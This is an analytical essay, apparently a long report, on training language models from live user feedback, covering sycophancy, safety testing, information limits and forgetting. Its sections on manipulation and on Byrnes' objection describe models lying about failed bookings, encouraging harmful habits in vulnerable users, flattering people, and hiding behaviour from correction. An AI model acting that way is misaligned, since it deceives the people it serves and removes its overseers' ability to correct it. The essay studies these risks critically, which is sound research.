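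| Product | What improved | What else the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Acceptance rate | Number of suggestions |
| Composer | Lasting edits, dissatisfied follow-ups, delay | Coding tests before each release, without published scores |
| Meta's chatbot | Love reactions | Helpfulness, safety, tone and length |
| AdLlama | Click-through rate | Number of advertisements and variations |

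None of these reports tests whether the model improved at unrelated tasks. We don't know whether corrections from programmers made Composer better at mathematics, or whether writing advertisements made AdLlama better at writing letters. Even within advertising, Jiang and colleagues leave open whether AdLlama became less creative or worse at following an advertiser's instructions about tone.

Meta's chatbot comes closest to a test of transfer, because its helpfulness score covers general conversation, instruction following and reasoning. That score fell as training gave more weight to users' heart reactions. The drop doesn't support the idea that user reactions teach general skills, but it doesn't rule it out either, because training a model for several goals at once may make it worse at some of them.

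The companies wanted better products, so they had little reason to look for transfer. Jackson and colleagues present specialisation as an advantage of live training and want to adapt Composer to particular organisations. The startup Trajectory sells a similar service, retraining open models on feedback from its customers' products. Inc. Russia reports that two of those customers, Harvey and Rogo, use it to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation. If this approach spreads, it could produce thousands of capable specialised models but no single model that can do all their tasks. To build a general model, somebody would have to pool what the specialised models learned, and businesses may not want to share that with competitors.

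### Whether the largest AI companies do this

No frontier laboratory appears to have announced that it continually updates a released model's weights from user sessions. Elon Musk has made the closest claim. He released a public beta of xAI's Grok 4.2 in February 2026 and, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, promised weekly improvements based on real use and user feedback. But xAI could improve Grok every week by changing its instructions or tools, or by training it on other data, so the promise doesn't show that Grok learns from its conversations as Composer does.

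Laboratories can also use old conversations to train their next model, and OpenAI lists information from users among its training data. However, a model trained this way does not learn from conversations while it is in use.

Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. But in August of that year, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* still described existing continual learning as large collections of text files that software inserts into an agent's context. It added that Claude's memory often brings up irrelevant facts, for example by connecting a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

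### Testing a model that changes every day

Fixed weights keep a company's tests valid, and Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says they also help build trust. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, he explains that a model with fixed weights that worked yesterday should work today. One that keeps learning might behave differently for different users, which he thinks raises problems of security and consistency.

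Frequent updates make thorough testing difficult. A five-hour cycle could produce about 1,750 versions a year, and the model would be about 33 versions ahead by the time a week-long safety evaluation finished. Automatic tests are faster, but they catch only the failures someone thought to test for. The evaluations Cursor describes for Composer 2 cover coding and interaction quality, such as how the model handles ambiguous requests and interruptions.

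Small changes can also add up unnoticed. Suppose each update makes a model 0.02 percentage points more likely to comply with a dangerous request, and the test detects only changes of at least one point. After 100 updates, or about three weeks, the rate would have risen by two points, but comparing each version with the previous one would never detect the increase. Comparing every version with a fixed reference would detect it.

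Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an essay from August 2026, that the time between training and release will no longer be special if models keep changing after release. Many proposals for regulation assume that a company finishes training a model before releasing it, so a government can require safety checks in between. If governments want to evaluate AI companies, Patel would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections, and he thinks it unwise to lock in any safety regime while the technology is changing so quickly.

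He adds that most current AI safety techniques aim to make a fixed set of weights behave well. Keeping a model safe while it continues to learn is more like raising children, who will meet bad ideas in the world. Parents can only hope they have given their children enough sense and decency to cope.

Patel is right that one test before the first release would not be enough. But frequent updates don't have to end testing before release. Cursor can update Composer several times a day and still tests each version first, so there are more chances to catch problems before release than there used to be. A regulator could require quick automatic checks at every release, with a full evaluation at intervals or after a certain amount of change. Inspections alone would leave large gaps, since a quarterly one would examine about one version in 440. Uncertainty about the technology is a reason to make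 rules easy to revise, but it doesn't rule out having some now.

The researchers whose model edited its own weights want a person to approve every self-made model, the Rio Times reports, which is a stricter check than Patel wants. They were not replying to Patel, and their model worked on mathematics problems without any users, but their rule depends on the kind of check between versions that he expects to become meaningless. They have some reason for caution, because the three smaller models they tried either made no edit or broke themselves. Trajectory's founders also insist that people keep control of retraining. At Composer's pace, one person could approve four or five versions a day, but only by leaving most of the judgement to automatic tests.

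### Hostile feedback, privacy and consent

Patel worries that people could plant hidden behaviours or malicious tendencies in a model that learns from many users. Meta's results suggest that safety can suffer even without a deliberate attack. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model learned to penalise some valid ones. Filtering the data made little difference, and Han and colleagues left adversarial examples in, relying on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts.

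Large batches dilute one person's influence, but a coordinated group could do more damage, especially where feedback is so rare that a few accounts supply much of it. Companies could limit how much each account affects the model, though this would also weaken feedback from experts who know things most users don't.

People whose behaviour is used for training often give only weak consent. Meta's researchers analysed conversations with identifying details removed, relied on the platform's terms of service for consent, and had approval from an internal review board that considered the risk minimal. WildChat's contributors agreed more explicitly, sharing their conversations in exchange for free access. AdLlama's reward came from the clicks of people who weren't using the model at all. Training on live use also makes consent harder to withdraw, because a company can delete a conversation from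 its records but has no simple way to remove what the model learned from it.

Giving each customer a separate copy of the weights would keep one company's secrets out of another company's model, but Patel doubts that everyone could afford it. He estimates that a large model of a common design runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A big company could keep its own copy that busy, but an individual might need over 100 times as much computing power for the same work. If learning requires a full set of weights for each customer, this kind of privacy could be available mainly to large organisations. A small add-on to a shared model would be much cheaper.

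Patel also expects AI companies to bargain for data. They might subsidise customers who allow training on difficult, valuable work, and withhold their best models from businesses that refuse. Customers would also find it harder to leave, because switching to another company's model would be like replacing an employee who had spent months learning the business.

### Pressure to release early

Learning from deployment would also give companies a reason not to delay releases out of caution. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it publicly until June. If models improved mainly through use, a company that waited that long would lose four months of learning, and a rival with a weaker model could use the time to catch up. He expects the leading companies to benefit most, since a better model attracts more users with harder work, and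 their feedback improves the model further.

How strong the pressure to cut safety testing short is depends on how much a model learns from live feedback. Composer has plenty of users and gets feedback within an hour of most edits, yet the published gains in lasting edits and satisfaction are only 2% to 3%. If four months of deployment produced no more than that, a company would have little reason to shorten its testing. But Jackson and colleagues don't report how the gains build up over time, and forgetting could limit how much learning a model accumulates.

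They also expect the feedback to change. As agents work for hours without supervision, users will respond less often but judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Each response should be more informative, but a company will have to wait longer for it. The company would face much stronger pressure to release early if its model needed months of such feedback than if the model could learn what it needs from a few hundred willing testers.

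## Whether users reward competence or only approval

Premise 3 was that training on users' reactions makes a model more competent, not just better liked. Suppose a man with a cold has an important meeting on Friday and asks a chatbot whether to take some leftover antibiotics. The chatbot could tell him that it's sensible to act early and suggest a dose. Or it could explain that colds are caused by viruses, which antibiotics don't work on, and advise him to rest and see a doctor if he gets worse. He would give the first answer a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down.

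His *approval* is how he reacts at the time. His *satisfaction on reflection* is what he would think of the answer once he had seen the results and understood the relevant facts. *Correctness* is whether the claims are true and the advice is sound, whatever he thinks of them. The first answer wins his approval but is wrong. If a pharmacist later explained why, he would probably wish he had received the second. If nobody explains it, he may still rate the wrong answer highly a week later, because his cold will have cleared up by itself and he will credit the pills.

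The correct answer might disappoint him even on reflection. If he already doubted the pills and his real worry was the meeting, the chatbot could have suggested that he join by phone. A competent adviser has to get the facts right and deal with the person's actual problem, and users are much better at judging whether their problem was dealt with than whether the facts were right.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, argues that rewarding affirmation teaches models to confuse emotional support with agreement. The chatbot could sympathise with the man about his meeting without endorsing the antibiotics, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether he liked the sympathy or the endorsement.

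### How many users need to check

An example with invented numbers shows when approval leads training astray. Users approve of a correct but unwelcome answer 60% of the time. Users who don't check a pleasing wrong answer approve of it 75% of the time, and users who do check approve of it 10% of the time. If a share c of users check, the wrong answer's approval rate is:

0.75(1 − c) + 0.10c = 0.75 − 0.65c

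This is above 60% whenever c is below 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%. If approval earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, training will favour the wrong answer until about 23% of users check.

The example assumes that checking doesn't change how people rate the correct answer. If users who check approve of it 90% of the time, the threshold falls to about 16%. Either way, a minority of careful users can be enough. This is encouraging for subjects where checking is easy, such as programming, where most people run the code they ask for. It is less encouraging for medical questions, because very few people with a cold look up the evidence on antibiotics.

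### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

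OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift.

Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which won't reveal flattery if people like being flattered, so it had much the same weakness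 as the new reward.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and commits OpenAI to giving long-term satisfaction much more weight. That change would bring the reward closer to satisfaction on reflection, although the man with the cold could still remain satisfied for years.

It's hard to tell how much the ratings contributed. The shorter account says OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to shape its models, and the April update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can help spoil a model that hundreds of millions of people use, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. Users' reactions also helped expose the problem, since OpenAI monitored them among other signals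 that weekend.

### How often people prefer agreement

One bad update doesn't show that people usually reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for such a preference in three collections of human choices between answers. A language model rated how strongly each answer validated the user, on a scale from 0 to 6, and whether the user's claim was valid. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which people chose the more validating answer and subtracted the share in which they chose the less validating one:

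| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference is weak, and in all three collections the two answers most often tied. Much of it is also harmless, because agreeing with somebody who is right isn't sycophancy. When a Chatbot Arena user made a valid factual claim, the gap was 14.2 points. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn from such cases that agreement in general earns a reward.

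The last column is more worrying for training on users. If someone asks for reassurance that she was right to read her sister's diary, real users may be much more likely than hired annotators to prefer the answer that gives it. The gap in Chatbot Arena also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did, while among the crowdworkers it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

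Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer one possible reason in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They conjecture that ratings will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, because that person is likely to believe any misconception the request contains. When a model learns from its users, the same person nearly always does both. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture, but the three collections also differ in their instructions, their raters and the claims people made, and nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly.

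*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found similar evidence in ordinary use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, at 0.076% of conversations, and its most common cause was sycophantic validation. Users gave potentially distorting exchanges a thumbs-up more often than average. At least moderate potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development.

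Personalisation may make models more likely to agree with users who are wrong. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Jin and colleagues train with such profiles so that a vegan's request, for example, doesn't change the recipes other users get. A company that learns from users therefore has a reason to give the model profiles, even though they could also increase inappropriate agreement.

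### How training amplifies a small bias

A weak preference can still have a large effect on a model that trains hard on it. Shapira and colleagues analyse the usual form of RLHF, which maximises the reward while penalising drift from the original model. The ideal result is:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) × e^(k · r(x, y))

Here r is the reward for answer y to request x, and k sets how strongly training favors answers with higher reward. In the invented example, if 10% of users check answers, the pleasing wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.685 and the correct one earns 0.60. If the model originally gave the wrong answer 30% of the time, it will give it 50% of the time at k = 10 and 97% of the time at k = 50, even though only a slightly larger share of users approve of it than of the correct answer.

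A model that is confident of the right answer is better protected from users' mistakes. If it starts out giving the wrong answer 0.1% of the time, it does so only 0.2% of the time at k = 10 and about 7% of the time at k = 50. Knowledge from pretraining can therefore limit the effect of these mistakes for a while.

To see how often real reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the questions where the scores favoured agreement and more truthful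 on the others. Preference training can therefore improve accuracy on most questions while reducing it on a large minority, which an average score could hide.

A reward can also be useful up to a point and harmful beyond it. Suppose a model gives vague but correct answers 60% of the time, clear correct answers 39% of the time and flattering wrong answers 1% of the time. A reward model scores these 0, 1 and 2, while their true quality out of 10 is 5, 10 and 0. The same formula gives:

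| Training strength k | Average score from the reward model | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 2.1 |

At first, training mostly replaces vague answers with clear ones, because flattering answers are rare. As k grows, flattering answers become the most common because they score highest.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate it, and optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores for the answers kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and picked the one a smaller model scored highest, the large model's score followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the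 KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the smaller model. That score peaks at d = a/(2b).

Live training should help when a reward model overrates answers that real users would dislike, because the company can release the new version, collect fresh reactions and correct the reward. This is one advantage of Cursor's short cycle. But fresh reactions don't help when users prefer the wrong answer, as the people who tried the new GPT-4o apparently did.

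### Manipulation as a learned strategy

In the checking example, a model that treats everyone alike has to be correct once more than 23% of users check. A model that can tell who checks can give the pleasing wrong answer only to people who won't. If half of users check, giving everyone the correct answer earns 60% approval and giving everyone the wrong one earns 42.5%. Giving the wrong answer only to those who won't check, and the correct one to the rest, earns 67.5%. This raises the reward however few people don't check, so the 23% threshold no longer protects them.

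*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce this strategy. The researchers started with a small open Llama model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the Llama model on these simulated users' feedback.

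In one scenario, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking software returned an error that only the model could see. Admitting the error usually earned a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, people told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and it learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for supporting them.

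The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement, and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these users and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that checked a random sample of its conversations could easily miss this.

The obvious remedies had mixed results. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but steered more users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was.

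Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and some of their scenarios were artificial. In one, a user who took up a harmful habit was happier for it and rated the chatbot more highly. The experiments therefore don't show how often real people reward manipulation, but they do show that a few vulnerable users can be enough for a model to learn it. The harmful behaviour also often carried over to scenarios outside the training, so a model can transfer bad lessons as well as good ones. Real users have already taught models milder tricks, such as the cheerful goodbyes that earned Meta's chatbot more heart reactions.

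### Byrnes's objection to Silver and Sutton's plan

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on making RL agents safe, expects much worse from the plan that Silver and Sutton sketched, in which users' feedback adjusts a reward built from measurements of the world. His 2025 essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues as follows:

1. An agent can raise any measured reward in ways the user never wanted. If it earns reward for the steps on her fitness tracker, it could fasten the tracker to a paint shaker.
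2. Feedback from the user is one more signal to exploit. The agent could get better ratings by putting pressure on her or by changing what makes her happy.
3. Letting feedback choose how to combine the measurements doesn't help if every available combination rewards dangerous behaviour.
4. Developers now deal with bad behaviour by switching the agent off, correcting the reward and trying again. Once an agent plans well enough, it can anticipate the correction and hide what it is doing.
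5. Such an agent will cooperate only while cooperation serves its goals, and will turn on people when it doesn't.

Silver suggested on a DeepMind podcast that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice when its actions distressed people and change course, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that an agent could also manipulate the signs of distress.

Premise 3 could be true even if Byrnes is right. He expects these agents to become extremely competent, and dangerous because of it. His argument also applies mainly to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from RL, whereas today's language models get most of theirs from human writing. He considers these models' apparent kindness some evidence of real good behaviour. The third step is the most doubtful. His examples show that simple rewards become dangerous when a powerful agent maximises them, but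 not that every reward a network could learn would be dangerous. He thinks that a safe reward probably exists, but that nobody has a plan for finding one.

A commenter on the essay argued that reward hacking would hold back an AI's abilities as well as its good behaviour. A system rewarded for impressive-looking research would produce worthless papers, so developers would have to solve the problem before the system became powerful. Byrnes answered that developers could avoid this by giving the user a reward button and telling her to press it only when she was sure she wouldn't regret it. If the AI's job was to make a billion dollars, she could wait until the money was in her account and she had checked where it came from. He thinks this would work well enough to make such an AI very profitable, until it became capable of seizing the button.

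Another commenter expected developers' fixes to work in ordinary situations and fail in extreme ones. On that view, the outcome depends largely on how capable the AI is when the fixes fail. If they fail early, companies will have to find a better solution. Companies may not get that chance if the fixes fail after AI has automated AI research but before it can automate safety research. A third commenter suggested that RL might produce a collection of habits and aversions instead of an agent that deliberately pursues its reward. Byrnes thought an agent could be just as ruthless either way.

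### What users can't recognise

The reward button is also relevant to a more general objection, that people can't reward what they can't recognise as good. Suppose a chatbot drafts two leases for a landlord, and one contains an unenforceable clause that only a property lawyer would notice. If landlords like both drafts equally, both earn the same average reward, and training won't favour the sound one. If landlords prefer the flawed draft because it is easier to read, training will favour it. Users' judgement therefore seems to limit what a chatbot can learn from their approval.

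One reply is that judging is easier than doing. Byrnes points out that most people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. A model that tries many designs and learns from their judgments could become a better umbrella maker than any of its judges. The limit on what a model can learn this way is therefore well above what users can do themselves, but this doesn't help the landlord, who can't see the flaw. One commenter thought checking was much easier than solving in many fields. Byrnes disagreed about AI safety research, where experts have argued for years over which ideas work, so an AI could be rewarded for a convincing mistake.

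Waiting for the outcome helps if the outcome reveals the mistake. The landlord will discover the bad clause if a tenant challenges it in court, but most tenants never will. The man with the cold gets a result within a week, and it misleads him. The commenter who had raised reward hacking also objected that human grading is slow and expensive, and would stop an AI from improving far beyond what an expert can check. Byrnes replied that the user has to judge only the finished result and can leave the work to the AI. This is a good answer for a business that either makes money or doesn't, but a weaker one for advice whose effects are hard to separate from luck.

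Better tools could lead more users to check a chatbot's answers. The chatbot might show the landlord the law that each clause depends on, or run a test that he can repeat. But if a program can check the answer, it can supply the reward directly, and the user contributes only the problem. Another language model could check less clear-cut answers, but it has biases too. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges, instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played those values down.

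Giving expert users' votes more weight is the most promising solution for law and medicine. If 5% of users check the answers in the invented example, each of their votes would have to count about six times as much as anyone else's before training favoured the correct answer. The company would have to identify these users, and the model might be able to identify them too. It could then learn to give careful answers to lawyers and pleasing ones to landlords, much as the simulated therapist treated its vulnerable users differently. Asking lawyers to rate the answers given to landlords would probably prevent this, but the lawyers would then be doing the job of RLHF's paid annotators, and the improvement would no longer come from the people using the advice.

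Premise 3 is therefore much more likely to hold for software than for health, law or relationships. That may be enough to make learning from users useful, but not sufficient for general intelligence, because a generally capable adviser also has to tell people when they are wrong.

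## How much each interaction teaches and whether the lesson lasts

Premise 4 was that a model learns enough from each interaction, and that the learning lasts. The most it can learn from an interaction can be calculated in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, whether the user is rating a one-line reply or a month of work.

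### The information in a thousand messages

At the rates Jin and colleagues found in WildChat, 1,000 user messages include about 729 follow-ups. If a developer reduces each follow-up to a good-or-bad verdict on the previous answer, the model gets at most 729 bits. The same messages include about 265 corrections, averaging 272 characters each. English text carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the preceding ones, so the corrections contain at most about 72,000 bits. That is around 100 times as much as the verdicts, and it is the best argument for training on what users write instead of only on whether they are pleased.

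The model will learn less than this. If users approve of a share p of answers, the average verdict carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when p is 99%, because approval is then no surprise. Verdicts can also be wrong. If half of all answers are good and users misjudge one in five at random, a verdict carries about 0.28 bits of information about whether the answer was good.

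A correction such as "Make it shorter" also adds little if thousands of earlier users asked for the same thing, and the spelling of one user's surname is no use to anyone else. There may also be fewer corrections than Jin and colleagues counted. *WildReward* (2026), which used stricter criteria on a sample of 10,000 WildChat exchanges, classed about 82% of follow-ups as neutral and 17% as negative. At those rates, only about 131 of the 729 follow-ups would contain a verdict. If complaints are as long as Jin and colleagues' corrections, the most information their text could carry falls to about 34,000 bits.

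### Ord's comparison with pretraining

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a similar calculation for RL in general in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A token of text can teach a model at most about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick it from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Text becomes more predictable as the model learns, and Ord estimates that a token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In RL on tasks that a program marks right or wrong, the model has to write its whole solution to get at most one bit. Early reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem, and Ord guesses that an agent might write a million for a task that takes a person an hour or two. At that length, pretraining provides something like a million times as much information as RL for the same amount of computing.

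By Ord's estimate, the 72,000 bits of corrections are worth about 24,000 tokens of ordinary text, or a few chapters of a book.

Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits. Developers can give partial marks, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. He also accepts that some bits are worth more than others, since it nearly always matters whether an agent completed its task, but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely does. He thinks RL has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, and he expects the lack of information to limit how broad those skills are.

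In a follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark data to compare giving a reasoning model more computing power for RL training with giving it more when it answers. Training typically needed a 10,000-fold increase to match the gain from a 100-fold increase at answering time. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on RL scaling are thin, so the exact ratio deserves less weight than the basic point about one bit per attempt.

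### Finding the step that went wrong

Long tasks also make the single bit harder to use. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to prepare a company's accounts, and one bad step spoils the result. The owner's thumbs-down carries at most one bit, but identifying one step out of 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. RL researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The basic policy-gradient rule penalises all 100 steps alike and relies on later attempts to distinguish the bad step from the good ones. Ord quotes Steve Newman's worry that agents managing month-long projects would get only one bit of learning per month.

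If the owner writes, "You counted the March invoice twice," she solves most of the problem in one sentence. Self-distillation can then concentrate the correction on the words where the agent went wrong, because it gives each token its own value. But she can only write that if she knows where the mistake is. Someone who sees only the finished accounts may notice that the total looks too high without knowing why. If users come to judge mostly finished results, as Cursor's engineers expect, their reactions will be worse evidence of what caused a mistake.

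### Why a few bits can go a long way

RL works much better in practice than these figures suggest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay by a researcher who at first agreed with Ord, points out that RL often produces strong gains within ten weight updates, which pretraining almost never does. The essay argues that this is because RL's few bits are all about the task. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every word, and most of those words have nothing to do with whether a program runs or a proof is valid.

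Ten updates can involve many attempts, though. Chang and colleagues sampled 4,096 answers at a time in their mathematics training, so ten updates of that size would provide up to 40,960 bits. This is about as much information as 14,000 tokens of text, which is still very little for a large improvement.

The essay also explains that this only works on a model that is already strong, because RL can make a small, precise change to a model that sometimes succeeds but can't teach a language from scratch. Earlier RL systems had to learn everything from rewards and took millions of hours of play to master simple video games that a person picks up in minutes. Developers now give models extra text about a type of task before RL begins, so that the remaining change is small enough for RL to make.

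This essay is speculative and reports no experiments, but it fits the results from live products. Composer could already program before it was trained on users' reactions, which then improved it by 2% or 3%. The argument also assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. Users' approval often doesn't, so some of the few bits of information it provides will train the model toward the wrong behavior.

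### Pooling feedback from many users

Companies can make up for weak feedback by collecting a lot of it. If a service receives a billion messages a day, at 72 bits per message, its users' corrections would contain at most 72 billion bits a day, equivalent to 24 billion tokens of text. At that rate, matching the 15.1 trillion tokens in the main pretraining run of the largest K2-Horizon model would take about 21 months. Combining feedback from many users also averages out mistakes. Detecting a two-point difference in success rates took 10,000 election campaigns in the earlier example, but a popular chatbot can have 10,000 similar conversations in minutes.

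In a 2025 essay, Patel argued that once models learn as people do, every copy of a model could share what it learns on the job with the others. He thought this could produce an intelligence explosion even without further improvements to the algorithms.

For now, pooling feedback from many users works best for lessons that many people can teach. A million users can show a model that they dislike long introductions, but far fewer can explain how to restore a medieval organ, and only one person can say how she likes her own reports. Pooling also does more to broaden what a model learns than to speed up its learning, because the model still needs many conversations for each lesson.

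### How new lessons damage old ones

A model can also lose what it has learned. Suppose its choice of date format depends on a weight s that affects all customers and a weight for each country, b for Britain and a for America. The model writes the day first with probability σ(s + b) for British customers and σ(s + a) for Americans, where the function σ turns a score into a probability. At the start, s and b are 0 and a is −2, so the model writes the day first for 50% of British customers and 12% of Americans.

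British users then correct the model until their score reaches 4, which gives them a 98% probability of getting day-first dates. Each correction raises s and b by the same amount, so both end up at 2. This also raises the American score from −2 to 0, so Americans now get day-first dates half the time, even though none of them asked for the change.

This is catastrophic forgetting on a tiny scale. Real networks have billions of weights that affect many tasks at once. Transformer reports that researchers first observed the problem more than 35 years ago in very small networks, and mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) instead cite studies in which larger models and more pretraining data reduced forgetting, though they agree that the problem persists.

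Networks can also lose plasticity, meaning they become worse at learning anything new. During long training, some units stop responding to any input, and some weights grow so large that further updates hardly change them. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and other researchers showed that standard networks trained on one task after another eventually learned new tasks no better than a shallow network. A company that tested only its model's old skills wouldn't notice this, because a model can retain those skills and still be unable to learn new ones.

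### Replay, added modules and fresh units

The oldest remedy for forgetting is *replay*, which mixes old examples with new ones. In the date example, the developer would add some American conversations to each batch of British corrections. Whenever the shared weight rose, the American examples would push it back down, so training would end up changing mainly the British weight. Developers already do this, but they have to store the old data and decide which skills are worth protecting. Replay also takes more computing power as they protect more skills.

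A developer can also freeze the original weights and train a small *added module*. The most popular version, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a large table of weights W with:

W′ = W + BA

Here B and A are two much smaller tables, and training changes only these. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many. British customers could have their own B and A, while American customers would keep the original model.

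Each module needs only about as much memory as a short phone video, Transformer reports, but this method suits small changes better than large ones. It also keeps each customer's lessons in a separate module, so even thousands of modules don't produce one model that has learned from every customer. Merging the modules would change the shared weights again and bring back the risk of forgetting.

*Continual backpropagation*, from the same 2024 research by Dohare, Sutton and others, is designed to maintain plasticity. The algorithm trains the network as usual and keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the output. At intervals, it reinitializes a very small share of the units, choosing those with the lowest scores. It gives them new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero so that they don't disturb what the network already does. It then protects them from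 replacement for a while so that they have time to become useful. This gives the network a steady supply of fresh units to learn with. The algorithm doesn't protect every old skill, because a unit that contributes little to current tasks may have been important for an earlier one.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

RL itself protects old skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, trying dozens of settings for each. Then they measured the effect on other skills, such as programming and common-sense reasoning for the language model, or opening drawers for the robot.

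With RL, scores on the old skills barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by degrading the old skills. It did worst in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large drops in old skills.

The best predictor of forgetting the researchers found was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, which measures how much training changed the model's answers there. In a small image-recognition network, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

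The image network shows why RL changes a model less than fine-tuning on labeled examples does. The network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, it starts with a 60% probability of answering "4", 10% of answering "8" and 30% of giving an odd digit. RL rewards both even answers, so it removes the odd ones and leaves the even ones in their old proportions, 86% to 14%. Fine-tuning on examples that always label the picture "8" also produces perfect accuracy, but it moves all the probability to an answer that started at 10%. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 0.36 after RL and 2.30 after fine-tuning.

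Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal then fine-tuned the network on examples chosen to keep that divergence as small as possible, which caused even less forgetting than RL. Training a language model only on its own correct answers also worked about as well as full RL. The advantage therefore comes from learning close to what the model already does, which RL achieves by sampling the model's own answers. This is a reason to prefer live training, in which users react to answers the model has just written, over training on old conversations with a different chatbot.

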